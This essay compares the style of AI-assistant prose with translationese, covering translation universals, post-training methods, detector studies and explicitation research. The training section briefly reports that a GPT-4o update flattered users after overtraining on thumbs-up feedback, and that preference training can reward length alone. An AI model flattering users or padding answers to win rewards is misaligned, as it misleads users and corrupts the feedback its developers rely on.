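# Does AI assistant prose resemble translated text? Explicitation, simplification and normalization in instruction-tuned models

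## Translated language as a third code, and how an assistant gets its voice

Translated texts differ from texts written directly in the same language in ways a computer can count. A novel translated from English into Swedish will use some common words more often than a novel originally written in Swedish, and others less often, even if every sentence in it is good Swedish. Translation scholars have measured such differences since the 1980s and call them translationese. Some treat translated language as a variety of its own, a "third code".

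Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also have a style that many readers recognise. They run on instruction-tuned language models, which are trained first to predict text and then to answer requests. Much of what people notice in the prose would be familiar to someone who studies translations: explicit statements of what a person would leave unsaid, safe word choices, and answers that sound alike. Researchers have begun to test the resemblance directly, and *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports some level of translationese in model-written text in all the languages tested, including English. It is far from obvious why an English answer to an English question, which involves no translation, should resemble translated text.

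### The third code

In *Prolegomenon to a theory of translation* (1984), William Frawley described translation as recodification, in which a translator takes elements of one code, roughly a language with its rules and habits, and renders them in another. Frawley argued that because the translator has to keep both languages in view, the result is a new code that draws on the source language and the target language (the one the translator writes in) but is identical to neither. Laviosa and Liu, in *Translation Universals*, quote Frawley's claim that translation "emerges as a code in its own right", with its own standards, however derivative.

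That claim was theoretical, and the word counts came from other work. Porter, Ilchuk and Dombrowski, in *Linguistic Fingerprints on Translation's Lens*, recount how Martin Gellerstam compared word frequencies in novels written in Swedish with those in novels translated into Swedish from English, in the 1986 essay that made "translationese" popular. The word has often been used as an insult for the work of translators who lack experience or command of the language. Lapshinova-Koltunski and Kunilovskaya (2026), in *Lexicogrammatical and Discursive Features in Translation and Interpreting*, define it neutrally, as a frequency distribution of linguistic features that makes translations statistically distinct from non-translations. These features can be as ordinary as passives, pronouns and connectives, so an excellent translation may be full of translationese without any reader noticing. In a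 plot they reproduce, English-to-German translations fall between their English sources and comparable German originals, which illustrates the idea of a third code quite literally.

The traces vary in strength. Among the past results that Lapshinova-Koltunski and Kunilovskaya collect, programs that tell translations from originals score 97.6 out of 100 on technical texts translated from English into Spanish, but only 59.4 on fiction translated from Ukrainian into Russian, a closely related language.

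### Four features and two laws

In 1993 Mona Baker proposed that certain features typically occur in translations, whatever the pair of languages. She called them universals, a name many scholars dispute. Her early list had six candidates, and her better-known 1996 list has four. Kwok, Laviosa and Liu (2023) describe each of the four in one line in *Lexical simplification in learner translation*.

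Explicitation means stating what the source, or comparable original writing, leaves the reader to infer. Øverås's *In Search of the Third Code* (1998) gives an example from a novel. In the English, a woman crosses her legs and balances an ashtray on one knee. The Norwegian translation begins, literally, "Then she crossed her legs". The added "then" states a sequence that English readers have to infer.

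Simplification means using a narrower vocabulary or easier sentence structure than comparable original writing. Normalization means following, and sometimes exaggerating, the typical patterns of the target language or register (the variety of language used in a particular situation, such as chat, news or academic prose). Levelling out means that texts of one kind resemble one another more than comparable original texts do, so it can only be seen across a collection of texts.

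Gideon Toury, whose work on such tendencies predates Baker's, preferred to call them laws and formulated two. The first, the law of growing standardization, is that the particular patterns of an original give way to the habitual options of the target language. The second, the law of interference, is that features of the source text's make-up tend to carry over into the translation. Interference need not produce errors. Laviosa and Liu explain that Toury also counted cases where a translator, repeatedly prompted by the source text, uses an existing target-language construction more often than native authors would.

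Growing standardization overlaps heavily with Baker's normalization. Baker's features don't include interference, because Baker defined universals to exclude whatever comes from specific languages. Later summaries sometimes blur this distinction. For example, *Using Translation Techniques to Characterize MT Outputs* (Alvarez-Vidal, de Campo and colleagues, 2025) lists interference as one of Baker's universals. The distinction matters for assistant prose because a model that answers an English question in English has no foreign text as a source of interference, so any likeness to translation in that setting has to come mostly from Baker's features and standardization.

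Toury meant these as probabilistic laws that depend on conditions. The more marginal translations are in a culture, the more they conform to its established conventions. Experienced translators let less of the source show through. Readers tolerate more interference when the source language has prestige. The question for both human translators and language models is therefore how strongly a tendency operates in given circumstances.

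*Hypotheses about translation universals*, by Chesterman, distinguishes a translation's equivalence to its source text from its "textual fit" with texts of the same kind written directly in the target language. Chesterman calls regular differences from the source S-universals and regular differences from comparable non-translations T-universals. The claim that translations run longer than their sources is about an S-universal, and the claim that they use fewer different words than native writing is about a T-universal.

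Scholars had been using the same labels whether they compared translations with their sources or with untranslated texts in the target language, and Chesterman complains that this makes results hard to compare. Suppose a German translation adds connectives that its English source lacked. The translation is more explicit than its source, but if German authors use that many connectives anyway, it is no more explicit than ordinary German. The label "explicitation" then fits only the comparison with the source.

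### From predictor to assistant

An AI assistant starts as a base model, which its developers train on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the training that follows, notes that "a base model does not answer you." *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, gives the example of a small open model that receives an instruction and continues it as though it were the beginning of a document. A base model can produce many voices, depending on what the text so far resembles.

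Everything afterwards is called post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, also called instruction tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers paired with instructions. The source of these examples affects the model's style. OpenAI, describing how it updates ChatGPT, writes of "ideal responses written by humans or existing models", so a new assistant may pick up part of its manner from an older one.

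Preference training comes next. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, sets out the standard procedure. The fine-tuned model produces several answers to the same prompt, and people rank or compare them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. Finally they adjust the assistant so that its answers earn high predicted rewards, usually with a penalty for straying too far from a reference model. In symbols, training raises the average value of

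r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

where r is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a large β the prose stays close to the example answers. With a small one the reward model's preferences have more room to reshape it. A cheaper method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and adjusts the assistant on the preference pairs themselves.

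Many developers add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks, for example, whether the answer to a maths problem matches the known one or whether code passes its tests. The program does not grade the wording. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this kind of training as a method for tasks that require factual correctness.

Human raters partly decide how an assistant sounds by choosing between pairs of answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that pairwise comparison may hide how strong a preference is. A rater who mildly prefers the politer answer records the same choice as one who finds the other answer useless. Developers can also use a language model as the judge, which is cheaper at scale, but the model may pass on its own biases.

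Sometimes post-training involves no new raters. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly described post-training recipe, collected no new annotations and scored open-ended answers with a publicly available reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B. The standard of good prose at that stage was this model's score, combined with a length penalty that lowers the score of over-long answers whose raw score is positive.

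Companies also write their preferences down. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes OpenAI's public Model Spec as the company's "formal framework for model behavior". In the February 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) made as many instructions as possible "guidelines", which context can implicitly override. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate lifts the guideline against swearing. On this account, the assistant voice is the default users get when they ask for nothing else, so findings from a study that samples only default answers apply only to that default.

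Users' feedback also shapes an assistant's voice, occasionally with bad results. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the company attributed the flattery to overtraining on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down reactions, which had weakened the influence of other reward models. Some testers had sensed that the new version was slightly off, but the company released it because user evaluations were favourable.

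### One message, three ways

The following example is constructed. No translator and no model produced any of it, and it proves nothing about either; it only shows what the labels refer to. The plain draft is a note to a friend:

> Can't do Thursday, boiler's packed up again. Reckon Friday's safer. Bring the blue folder if you've still got it.

A version with the traits of a translation, as if from German:

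> On Thursday I cannot come, because the boiler has broken down again. I think that Friday is safer. Please bring the blue folder with you, if you still have it.

A version in the assistant voice:

> Hi! Unfortunately, I won't be able to make it on Thursday, as my boiler has broken down again. I think Friday would be a safer option. If you still have the blue folder, could you please bring it along? Thanks so much for understanding!

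| Feature | Translation-like version | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| Explicitation | "because" states the causal link; "I", "that" and "with you" fill gaps | "as" states the causal link; "unfortunately" names an attitude; "my" says whose boiler |
| Simplification | "broken down" and "think" replace "packed up" and "reckon" | the same replacements |
| Normalization | full standard sentences, no contractions | a polite e-mail, with greeting, softened request and thanks |
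| Interference | "On Thursday" comes first, as it easily would in German | none, since there is no foreign source |
| Levelling out | invisible in one message | invisible in one message |

The missing contractions and the optional "that" match work by Maeve Olohan, mentioned by Porter and colleagues, which found fewer contractions and more uses of the optional "that" in translated English. The assistant's closing thanks is harder to classify. It could be called normalization, because polite e-mails often end that way, but it isn't explicitation, because the draft contains no thanks to make explicit.

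### Three comparisons

Evidence about assistant prose comes from comparing it with something, and the choice of that something limits the conclusion.

Baker's method compares two collections of texts in the same language, one of translations and one of original writing, matched for length, subject, variety of language and period. The equivalent for models compares assistant answers with human writing of the same kind. Such a comparison can show that a difference exists and how large it is, but it is weak evidence of the cause. Laviosa and Liu report two standard objections. The collections have to match almost perfectly, or some unrelated variable may produce the difference, and the method doesn't account for the influence of the source language. Matching is even harder with models, since assistant e-mails will look formal beside text messages and chatty beside contracts.

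Comparing a text with its source, as Øverås did, shows what changed. Øverås took the first fifty sentences of forty extracts from novels, half translated from English into Norwegian and half the other way, and counted shifts towards the explicit and towards the implicit, leaving out those that grammar required. This method separates a writer's choices from the requirements of the language, and it can reveal changes in meaning, which comparison with unrelated texts cannot. Finding out whether the result is unusual for its language also requires texts originally written in that language, and some researchers combine the two comparisons. Bernardini and Ferraresi, in a study that Laviosa and Liu describe, found that translators of computing texts into Italian used fewer English loanwords than Italian authors did, then checked the English sources to see how this came about. Comparison with a source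 has a narrower use for language models because most of their answers have no source text, but it works when someone gives the model a draft to rewrite, as with the note about the boiler.

The third comparison sets a base model against its tuned version. Translation studies has no exact counterpart, though the closest would be one translator's work before and after professional training. Because both versions start from the same network, differences between them point to post-training. The comparison is only possible when developers release both versions, and often they don't. *Olmo 3* (2025) notes that Qwen 3 32B, a widely used open model, has no released base, whereas the Olmo project publishes its intermediate stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists three base models, OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, for which developers released a checkpoint after every stage.

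*Narrative Flattening* (2026) observes that the few studies of post-training's side effects on creative writing typically compare a base model with one finished assistant. Those comparisons skip the intermediate versions, which can show when a model loses variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two Olmo 3 lines through the same three stages. The reasoning line lost its variety during supervised fine-tuning, and the conversational line lost it during DPO, a form of preference training. Preference training therefore explains the loss in the conversational line but largely not in the reasoning line. The paper also found that wording became more uniform on nearly all tasks during the stage with verifiable rewards, even though those rewards concern correctness.

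Subtracting the base from the tuned model also has problems, because a base model continues a text while an assistant answers a request, so their outputs may differ in register regardless of raters' preferences. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026), which covers 17 models and 24 features, attributes much of the AI style to this kind of shift, because deployment disproportionately elicits formal, expository contexts. It also reports that training on human feedback does not make the style worse. This need not contradict the Olmo result, since frequency of features and variety across answers are different measurements, but it means that a gap between base and tuned prose is not necessarily due to the raters.

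The base model may also have learned from text that other models wrote. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that davinci-002, an old base model from OpenAI, came notably close to human texts, and suggests this is partly because it was the last model in the comparison trained without synthetic text from earlier models. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the base version of Llama 3.1, a newer model, had the best overall result.

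An assistant may also sound translated because it learned from translations. According to *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), all leading models have probably trained on a large share of machine-translated text, especially in languages with less material online. If so, a base model may already write translationese, and comparing it with its tuned version could miss the trait because both have it. Post-training can also include translations. The same paper cites findings that models instruction-tuned on translated data develop weaker preferences for natural, idiomatic language.

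## Translationese: does a translation detector flag assistant text?

A direct way to test whether assistants write translationese is to build a program that separates translations from originals, then run it on assistant text. Researchers have had such programs for about twenty years, and they work mostly by counting very common words.

### What a detector counts

In *On the features of translationese*, Volansky, Ordan and Wintner (2015) turned translation scholars' hypotheses into features a computer can count, then trained a separate classifier on each set of counts to test how well it could tell translated English from original English. Guessing would be right about half the time. The accuracies below are listed in *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, in which Maria Valentini and colleagues applied the best of these features to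 text by language models.

| Feature | What it counts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | average words per sentence | 65% |
| Word length | average letters per word | 66% |
| Type-token ratio | different words divided by all words | 72% |
| Pronouns | how often each pronoun occurs | 77% |
| Punctuation | how often punctuation marks occur | 81% |
| Function words | how often each small grammatical word occurs ("the", "of", "also") | 96% |
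| Part-of-speech sequences | runs of one, two or three word classes, such as article–adjective–noun | 90%, 97% and 98% |
| Contextual function words | runs of three with at least two function words, such as "the [noun] of" | 100% |

Sentence length, word length and variety of vocabulary ought to differ if translators simplify, but they separate translated from original text rather poorly. Grammatical features do much better. None of the strong features depends on subject matter. This is deliberate, because a program that used content words might learn that speeches about Athens tend to come from Greek without learning anything about translation.

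Interference shows up in part-of-speech sequences. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) repeats a classic example from Gellerstam. English speakers say "a silly thing happened", and a translator may write *en fånig sak hände*, keeping the adjective and noun. Swedes would more readily write *något fånigt hände*, "something silly happened". A single sentence like this isn't enough to identify a translation, but a novel with many of them has more adjective-noun pairs than one written in Swedish. Different source languages make different patterns more frequent, so classifiers can identify which language a text was translated from, as Moshe Koppel and Noam Ordan showed in 2011.

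A linear classifier adds the counts up into one score:

s = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is one measurement of the text, put on a common scale. Each w is a weight fixed during training, and b is a constant. The detector labels a text "translated" if its score is above zero and "original" if it is below. In the German detector that Valentini and colleagues trained, *auch* ("also", "too") has a weight of −0.327, the largest of any feature in absolute value, and *äußerst* ("extremely") has a weight of +0.200. If nothing else changes, one extra unit of *auch* moves a text's score 0.327 towards "original", and about 1.6 extra units of *äußerst* would move it back.

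The weights reflect patterns in the training texts, not the reasons for those patterns. A plausible reason for the weight on *auch* is that German speakers often use it as a particle where English has no corresponding word, so nothing in an English source prompts the translator to add it.

The detector also classifies every text as either a translation or an original, so a recipe or a machine's imitation of a speech will get one of those labels even if it resembles neither very much.

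### Two assistants, five languages

Valentini and colleagues trained one detector each for German, Spanish, Greek, English and Pashto. For the first four, they used passages of about 2,000 tokens from Europarl, the proceedings of the European Parliament from 1996 to 2012. In German and Spanish, half of the 8,000 passages were speeches originally given in that language, and half were human translations from English. For Pashto, they had only 1,000 short extracts, mostly from Wikipedia, half of them translated from English. People wrote or translated all the training text, because a detector trained on machine translation might learn the habits of one translation system. On human texts held back for testing, the four Europarl detectors were right more than 99% of the time, and the Pashto detector was right 87.5% of the time.

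The team then had two instruction-tuned models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, write texts to match the test set. For the Europarl languages, they gave the models the first sentence of a speech and asked them to continue it in the same style. For Pashto, they gave the title of a Wikipedia article and asked for the first ten sentences. Because the models were imitating political speeches and encyclopaedia articles, the results are evidence of how assistants write German or Spanish in general, but only indirect evidence of how they write when answering questions.

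The prompts may themselves have contained translationese. Their opening sentences came from speeches made in English, and the team put the prompts through Google Translate. For German and Spanish, native speakers rewrote the instructions in their own words to keep translationese out, but the opening sentences may still have been translations. If so, a model that continued in the same style was only following the prompt.

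The detector might react to machine writing rather than to translation. To test this, Valentini and colleagues translated human speeches with Google Translate, Gemini and Llama. They also had Gemini and Llama write texts in English, then translated those with Google Translate. Human and model texts should score about the same after Google translates both if the detector responds to translation, but differently if it responds to some quirk of the models. The detectors did well on the translated human speeches, although they had not been trained on machine translations. They flagged every German translation by Gemini and Llama, at least 92% of those into Spanish, Greek and English, and about 80% of those into Pashto.

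When the models wrote directly in German, the detector flagged 60.2% of Gemini's texts and 37.6% of Llama's as translated. In Spanish, the figures were 56.6% and 34.7%. The same detectors almost always flagged real translations and almost never flagged native speeches, so the models' rates fall well between the two. These percentages count every text classified as translated, however narrowly, so a model whose texts all sat close to the threshold could easily score 60%.

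Llama's Spanish exposes a weakness of the method. The detector flagged Llama's texts less often when Llama wrote in English and Google translated the result than when Llama wrote in Spanish directly, although the translated texts should have been flagged more often. The team noticed that Llama's texts contain very few articles and use *el* ("the") less than half as often as Gemini's texts or human ones. In the Spanish detector *el* has a weight of +0.119, so leaving it out lowers the score and makes a text look more native, even though Spanish with too few articles is odd.

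The models did better in Greek and Pashto than in German and Spanish, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that models produce more translationese in languages where they are weaker. Valentini and colleagues offer three guesses. Greek and Pashto word order is very flexible, so English patterns may break fewer rules there. German and Spanish are more similar to English, which may make English patterns harder to suppress. Or the training data may contain less translated Greek and Pashto. The third guess fits poorly with findings cited in *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* that the share of machine-translated web text is higher in languages with fewer resources. The Pashto result is also weak because the detector was least accurate in that language, the genre was different, and some of the Wikipedia articles treated as native may have been translations.

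### The English result

The evidence is weakest for English. The main English detector flagged some of the models' texts, but the effect nearly disappeared when Valentini and colleagues repeated the test with a detector trained on Europarl-UdS, a filtered version of the same proceedings that keeps only speeches confirmed to be by native speakers. German texts still scored as translated 18–26% more than English ones, presumably in percentage points.

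The filtered data suggest that some of the first detectors' near-perfect accuracy came from something other than translation. The English detector's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 94.2% with the same number of training passages. But the filtered detectors are also less sensitive. The German one flagged only 60.6% of the speeches that Llama had translated from English, while the original detector flagged all of them. The filtered English set had no machine-translated human speeches for the same check. The near-absence of an effect in English could therefore partly reflect lower sensitivity, though it is still the best-controlled result available for that language.

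The German and Spanish detectors were trained only on translations from English, so they can pick up English habits as well as any general habits of translators. The English detector was trained on translations from ten languages and can't detect English interference, because English habits are normal in English. If assistants shared the general habits that Baker described, the English detector should have picked up many of them. The effect is clear in German and faint in English, as one would expect if most of the resemblance comes from English interference.

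That would be a rather ordinary finding about multilingual models and would do little to explain why English assistant prose sounds translated. It doesn't rule out explicitation or simplification in English, because these features include no direct measure of explicitness and only crude measures of simplicity.

### Common words and rare ones

The German models rarely used *äußerst*, the word that marks a translation, but their use of *auch* had shifted towards its frequency in translated texts. Valentini and colleagues found quite generally that the models mostly avoided rare words that would identify a text as translated, and differed from native writers in how often they used ordinary words.

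Valentini and colleagues think preference training is the likely reason, since a rater can object to a strange word but would hardly notice that *auch* appears a little too rarely. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. A model trained on plenty of native German might avoid *äußerst* even without feedback from raters.

A small annotation study also supports this. Native speakers who co-wrote the paper labelled 60 German and 60 Spanish sentences as translated or not, without knowing where each came from. The German annotator flagged none of Gemini's sentences, although the detector had flagged 60.2% of its passages. The same annotator flagged 37.5% of Llama's sentences, including the 12.5% marked as possibly either translated or generated. In Spanish the figure was 28.6% for both models. When the annotators gave reasons, they mostly cited unusual words or word combinations.

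The samples are tiny. Since the 60 sentences were spread over all the conditions, 37.5% probably means three sentences out of eight, and 28.6% two out of seven. The annotators also had a much harder task than the detector. They judged single sentences, which can't show how frequent *auch* is, while the detector was given about 2,000 tokens at a time. Even so, the detector may really have picked up more than the readers did, because classifiers beat professional translators at spotting translations in earlier research.

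### English inside, or translations in the training data?

Valentini and colleagues consider two explanations for the German and Spanish results. The models may do much of their processing in a form close to English and convert the result at the end, as some studies of their internal states suggest. Or their training data may include a lot of translated German and Spanish, which they imitate. Either would produce English habits in German prose, so the detector's results can't distinguish between them.

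Separate evidence suggests that training data alone can leave such traces. For *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning*, Jenny Kunz trained small models from scratch on English machine-translated from 24 other languages, one language per model. Kunz then measured each model's perplexity, or how poorly it predicts a text, on the translations used to train the others. Perplexity tended to be lower when the two source languages had more similar syntax. The correlation was modest, about −0.25 for the smaller training sets and −0.23 for the larger, but it means that a trace of the source language survived both the translation and the training. Internal translation can't account for that trace, because the models were trained only on English.

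The experiment shows that the training-data explanation can work, but not that it accounts for Gemini's German. The models had 125 million parameters and were trained on at most a gigabyte of text, and Kunz measured how well they predicted text, not what they wrote. Valentini and colleagues suggest testing models whose training data is documented. If such a model had been trained on very little translated German but still wrote German with English patterns, internal processing would become the better explanation.

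Giving a model an English sentence to work from pulls it towards literal wording. Kunz and colleagues took 600 lines of English film and television subtitles and paired a machine translation of each with a more idiomatic Swedish version by a human annotator. The instruction-tuned Gemma 3 12B assigned a higher probability to the human version than to the output of OPUS-MT, an older translation system, in 58.3% of pairs without the English sentence in the prompt and 48.7% with it. This is interference in Toury's sense, with the source text available to the model. A user who asks a question in Swedish supplies no English sentence, so any similar pull has to come from inside the model or from its training.

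### What tuning might add

Valentini and colleagues tested two finished assistants and no base models, so we can't tell from their results whether instruction tuning created, increased or reduced the likeness. Other work shows that tuning can make a model more literal, at least when translating.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Literalism*, had several models translate 300 documents from English into Chinese or from German into English, and asked expert translators to mark passages that read as unnaturally literal. Such passages made up more than a fifth of the text in 45.0% of the translations into Chinese and 51.1% of those into English. Asking for a natural style in the prompt didn't reliably help, but asking a model to polish its own translation did, with GPT-4's rate falling from 43% to 25%. The models could evidently write more naturally than they did when told to translate.

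Li and colleagues suspected that the literalness came from the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning. In a sample of 500 examples from a training set made for translation models, the translators found the same heavy literalness in 40.4% of the English–Chinese examples and 34.2% of the German–English ones. Li and colleagues then tuned models on three versions of the data: the original reference translations, fresh translations by GPT-4, and the original references polished by GPT-4. The translators ranked the tuned models' output from best (1) to worst (3). The average ranks for the three versions, in that order, were 2.3, 2.2 and 1.4 for Chinese and 2.3, 2.0 and 1.7 for English. Removing the least natural fifth of the training examples also improved naturalness and quality.

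This is good evidence that models pick up literalness from their example answers, but it covers only translation, and Li and colleagues left pre-training and reinforcement learning for later work. Their automatic measure is also hard to interpret. They treat high perplexity as a sign of translationese because unnatural text is hard to predict. Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, warns that translations can also be easier to predict than idiomatic writing, because translators favour conventional phrasing. Both effects may be real, with clumsy literal phrases raising perplexity and standardized ones lowering it. A fall in perplexity after polishing could then mean less interference from the source language, more conventional phrasing, or both.

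Kunz also compared models before and after instruction tuning. The test set paired translationese with idiomatic Swedish, for example *Låt oss ta en titt*, a word-for-word "let us take a look", with *Kom så kollar vi*, roughly "come on, let's check". In the 134 pairs that allowed the fairest comparison, a Swedish version of Llama 3 8B preferred the idiomatic sentence 82.1% of the time before tuning and 59.7% after tuning on instructions machine-translated from English. Two much smaller models fell to 50%, which is chance. The larger model's score on one grammar test fell only slightly, from 98.6% to 98.2%.

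The translated examples may well have taught the models to prefer translationese. But Kunz had no comparison group tuned on instructions written in Swedish, so the loss might come partly from instruction tuning itself. Kunz also suggests that the formal, technical style of the answers contributed to the loss. If so, part of what looks like translationese is a change of register.

The later dataset by Kunz and colleagues makes it doubtful that tuning has one general effect. They ran eight base models and their tuned versions on the same sentences, without showing them the English. Compared with their base models, six of the eight tuned models chose the human Swedish more often over OPUS-MT's translation, and six chose it less often over GPT-5's. All of these changes were under four percentage points. On a filtered set of pairs from the earlier study, six of the eight tuned models again did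 worse than their base models, four of them by more than ten points. Tuning may have moved the models slightly away from the literal Swedish of an older translation system and towards the Swedish of another assistant, but the differences in the OPUS-MT and GPT-5 comparisons are too small to establish this.

All these tests measure which of two given sentences a model assigns a higher probability, which may not reflect how the model writes. Searches of preprints posted since mid-2025 found no study that compares the free writing of matched base and tuned models with human translations. Such a study looks feasible because a base model can continue a speech from its first sentence without instructions. Researchers could give a base model and its tuned version the same native opening, then run the German detector on what each writes.

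## Explicitation and its opposite, compression

The translation detectors didn't measure explicitness directly. Translation scholars study explicitation by comparing translations with their sources or by counting small words that are optional in English grammar.

The explicitation hypothesis comes from Shoshana Blum-Kulka's *Shifts of cohesion and coherence in translation* (1986, reprinted 2004), which draws on English–French and English–Hebrew translations. Blum-Kulka argued that translators must interpret a text before rendering it, and that this might make the translation more redundant than the original. The redundancy would appear in the connectives, pronouns and repeated nouns that tie sentences together. The hypothesis predicts that translations make these cohesive links more explicit than their originals do, even after allowing for differences between the two languages.

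Some explicitation is obligatory, the result of grammar rather than interpretation. Spanish has two verbs, *ser* and *estar*, where English has only "to be", so a translator into Spanish has to specify something the English leaves open. Optional explicitation adds a word that the grammar permits but doesn't require, such as "that" in "she said that she was tired", or "so" between two clauses. Explanatory explicitation supplies background. In one of the Norwegian novels Øverås examined, the narrator fishes out "a Hobby". The English translator wrote "a Hobby cigarette", presumably because English readers wouldn't know the brand.

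Kamenická (2007), in *Defining explicitation in translation*, distinguishes explicitation from addition, where nothing in the context of the source supports the new information. Explicit wording also needn't be more specific. A Czech translation of David Lodge's novel *Small World* replaced "Heathrow" with an airport "in London", which is vaguer but was probably clearer to Czech readers in 1988, when few of them travelled by air.

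Translators also do the reverse and leave readers to infer what the source stated. This is called compression when a writer does it by dropping optional words and fitting more information into fewer words.

### Counting an optional "that"

In 2000 Maeve Olohan and Mona Baker published a now-classic count of the optional "that" after forms of "say" and "tell". They compared English translations, mostly of fiction, with original imaginative writing in English. Olohan's *Leave it out!* reprints the counts and adds others from larger versions of the two collections, each with a little over six million words.

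| Optional wording | Translated English | Original English |
|---|---|---|
| "that" after "say" | 775 of 1,543 (50.2%) | 712 of 3,001 (23.7%) |
| "that" after "tell" | 719 of 1,146 (62.7%) | 997 of 2,405 (41.5%) |
| "that" after "promise" | 89 of 131 (67.9%) | 46 of 135 (34.1%) |
| "to" after "help" | 137 of 365 (37.5%) | 79 of 308 (about 26%) |
| "in order to" | 1,225 times | 250 times |

Translators kept "that" more often after all eight forms of "say" and "tell". Olohan and Baker took the difference as evidence of a subconscious tendency to explicitate, because translators were unlikely to plan where to put such a word.

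Olohan also noticed that the original texts often dropped "that", used contractions, and used "I" and "you" a lot, all of which are common in informal English. For example, combinations of "I" with "will", "have" and "am" occurred 23,409 times in the originals and 16,178 times in the translations. The originals may have contained more dialogue or informal narration, in which case the difference in the use of "that" is partly a difference of register.

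Øverås compared translations with their sources, which avoids this problem. In 1,000 sentences translated from English into Norwegian, Øverås found 347 shifts towards the explicit and 149 towards the implicit. In 1,000 sentences translated from Norwegian into English, the counts were 248 and 76. Of the 40 translations, 33 had more explicit shifts than implicit ones, four had equal numbers, and three had more implicit ones. Øverås concluded that the results confirmed Blum-Kulka's hypothesis, more strongly for translations into Norwegian. Translations into Norwegian did have more explicit shifts in total, but explicit shifts were a larger proportion of all shifts in translations into English, 77% against 70%.

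### Does translating itself cause explicitation?

In 2010 the linguist Viktor Becher called on scholars to abandon the idea that explicitation is inherent in translation. Becher accepts that translators explicitate, since differences in grammar, style and readers' knowledge give them many reasons to, but he disputes that the act of translating adds another. He points out that Blum-Kulka never explained why interpreting a text should make the result more explicit. A translator who has worked out an implied meaning can still leave it implied, as any author can. Kinga Klaudy's well-known list of types of explicitation includes one that is inherent in translation, but she gives examples only of the other types.

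Becher offered two simpler explanations for the extra optional "that" in translations. The first is interference from the source languages. The translations came from a range of languages, which Olohan and Baker didn't specify. French and Italian require a word for "that" after reporting verbs, so the extra "that" could be interference if the collection included many translations from such languages. The second is that translators may prefer conservative, formal English, which keeps "that" more often. In Baker's terms, this would be normalization.

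Becher also found ordinary causes for some of Øverås's examples. The Norwegian verb *knipse* can mean taking a snapshot, but English "click" can't on its own, so the translator wrote that a man "clicks his camera". Adding "cigarette" after the brand name "Hobby" helps foreign readers. Changing "St. Patrick is the greatest saint" to "is regarded as the greatest saint" altered the claim without making anything explicit.

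Even a comparison with the source can mislead. Dorothy Kenny studied clauses after the verb "say" in English translations of German fiction. Both "that" and its German equivalent, *dass*, are optional in such clauses. Of the English clauses with "that", 51% had no *dass* in the German, so the translators had added it. Of those without "that", only 21% had a *dass* that the translators had dropped. Kenny took this as an overall tendency to explicitate, but Becher objected that the percentages should be based on the German clauses. Kenny's figures allow a rough conversion, because 42% of the English clauses had "that". Of every 100 clauses, about 33 had *dass* in German, and the translators dropped it from 12 of them, or 37%. The other 67 had no *dass*, and the translators added "that" to 21 of them, or 32%. They made more additions than omissions only because more of the German clauses lacked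 *dass*.

Titik Murtisari (2014) notes in *Response to Becher's Two Papers on the Explicitation Hypothesis* that Becher criticised the studies and also asked scholars to give up the theory. The criticism is easier to accept than the conclusion, because a poorly supported hypothesis can still be true. Becher conceded that Øverås's surplus of explicit shifts in both directions was remarkable and needed an explanation. Differences between the two languages alone would be expected to make translations more explicit in one direction and less explicit in the other. Becher preferred Klaudy's "asymmetry hypothesis", which holds that translators who have a choice tend to take the explicit option and often pass up chances to be implicit. This is still a tendency to explicitate, but it doesn't require a separate kind of explicitation.

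Later work on the optional "that" has mostly supported Becher's doubts. De Sutter and Lefer (2019), in *On the need for a new research agenda for corpus-based translation studies*, argue that a writer's choice depends on many factors, such as text type and sentence complexity. They report that Olohan and Baker's main results don't hold up when several factors are analyzed together. *Is human translation more conservative than machine translation?* (2025) also found that people translating from Chinese chose more conservative English than original writers or machine translation systems did, in all the registers and grammatical features it covered.

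An extra "that" in an assistant's prose is therefore weak evidence of a likeness to translation. It may just be formal English.

### Longer answers and added explanations

Much of what seems explicit in assistants' answers goes beyond optional words. Assistants restate the question, announce what the answer will cover, link sentences with "however" and "therefore", and hedge. Not all of these habits count as explicitation. Restating the question fits Blum-Kulka's description well because it is purely redundant, since the reader just wrote the question. A connective often states a relation that the reader could have inferred. But a hedge such as "this may depend on your situation" can introduce a qualification that nothing in the context implied, which makes it an addition by Kamenická's test.

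Preference training could encourage all these habits, because it has tended to favour long answers. Prasann Singhal and colleagues investigated the link between length and reward in *A Long Way to Go* (2024). Clark, Martin and Mahowald cite it in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) for the finding that training on human feedback rewards longer outputs. If raters slightly prefer thorough answers, a reward model may learn to reward length itself, and the assistant can then score higher by adding almost any words.

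Length is a poor measure of explicitness, though. An answer can be long because it contains more facts or examples, and a list of ten restaurants is no more explicit than a list of five. To show that preference training makes assistants explicitate, researchers would have to count the words that state what a reader could have inferred.

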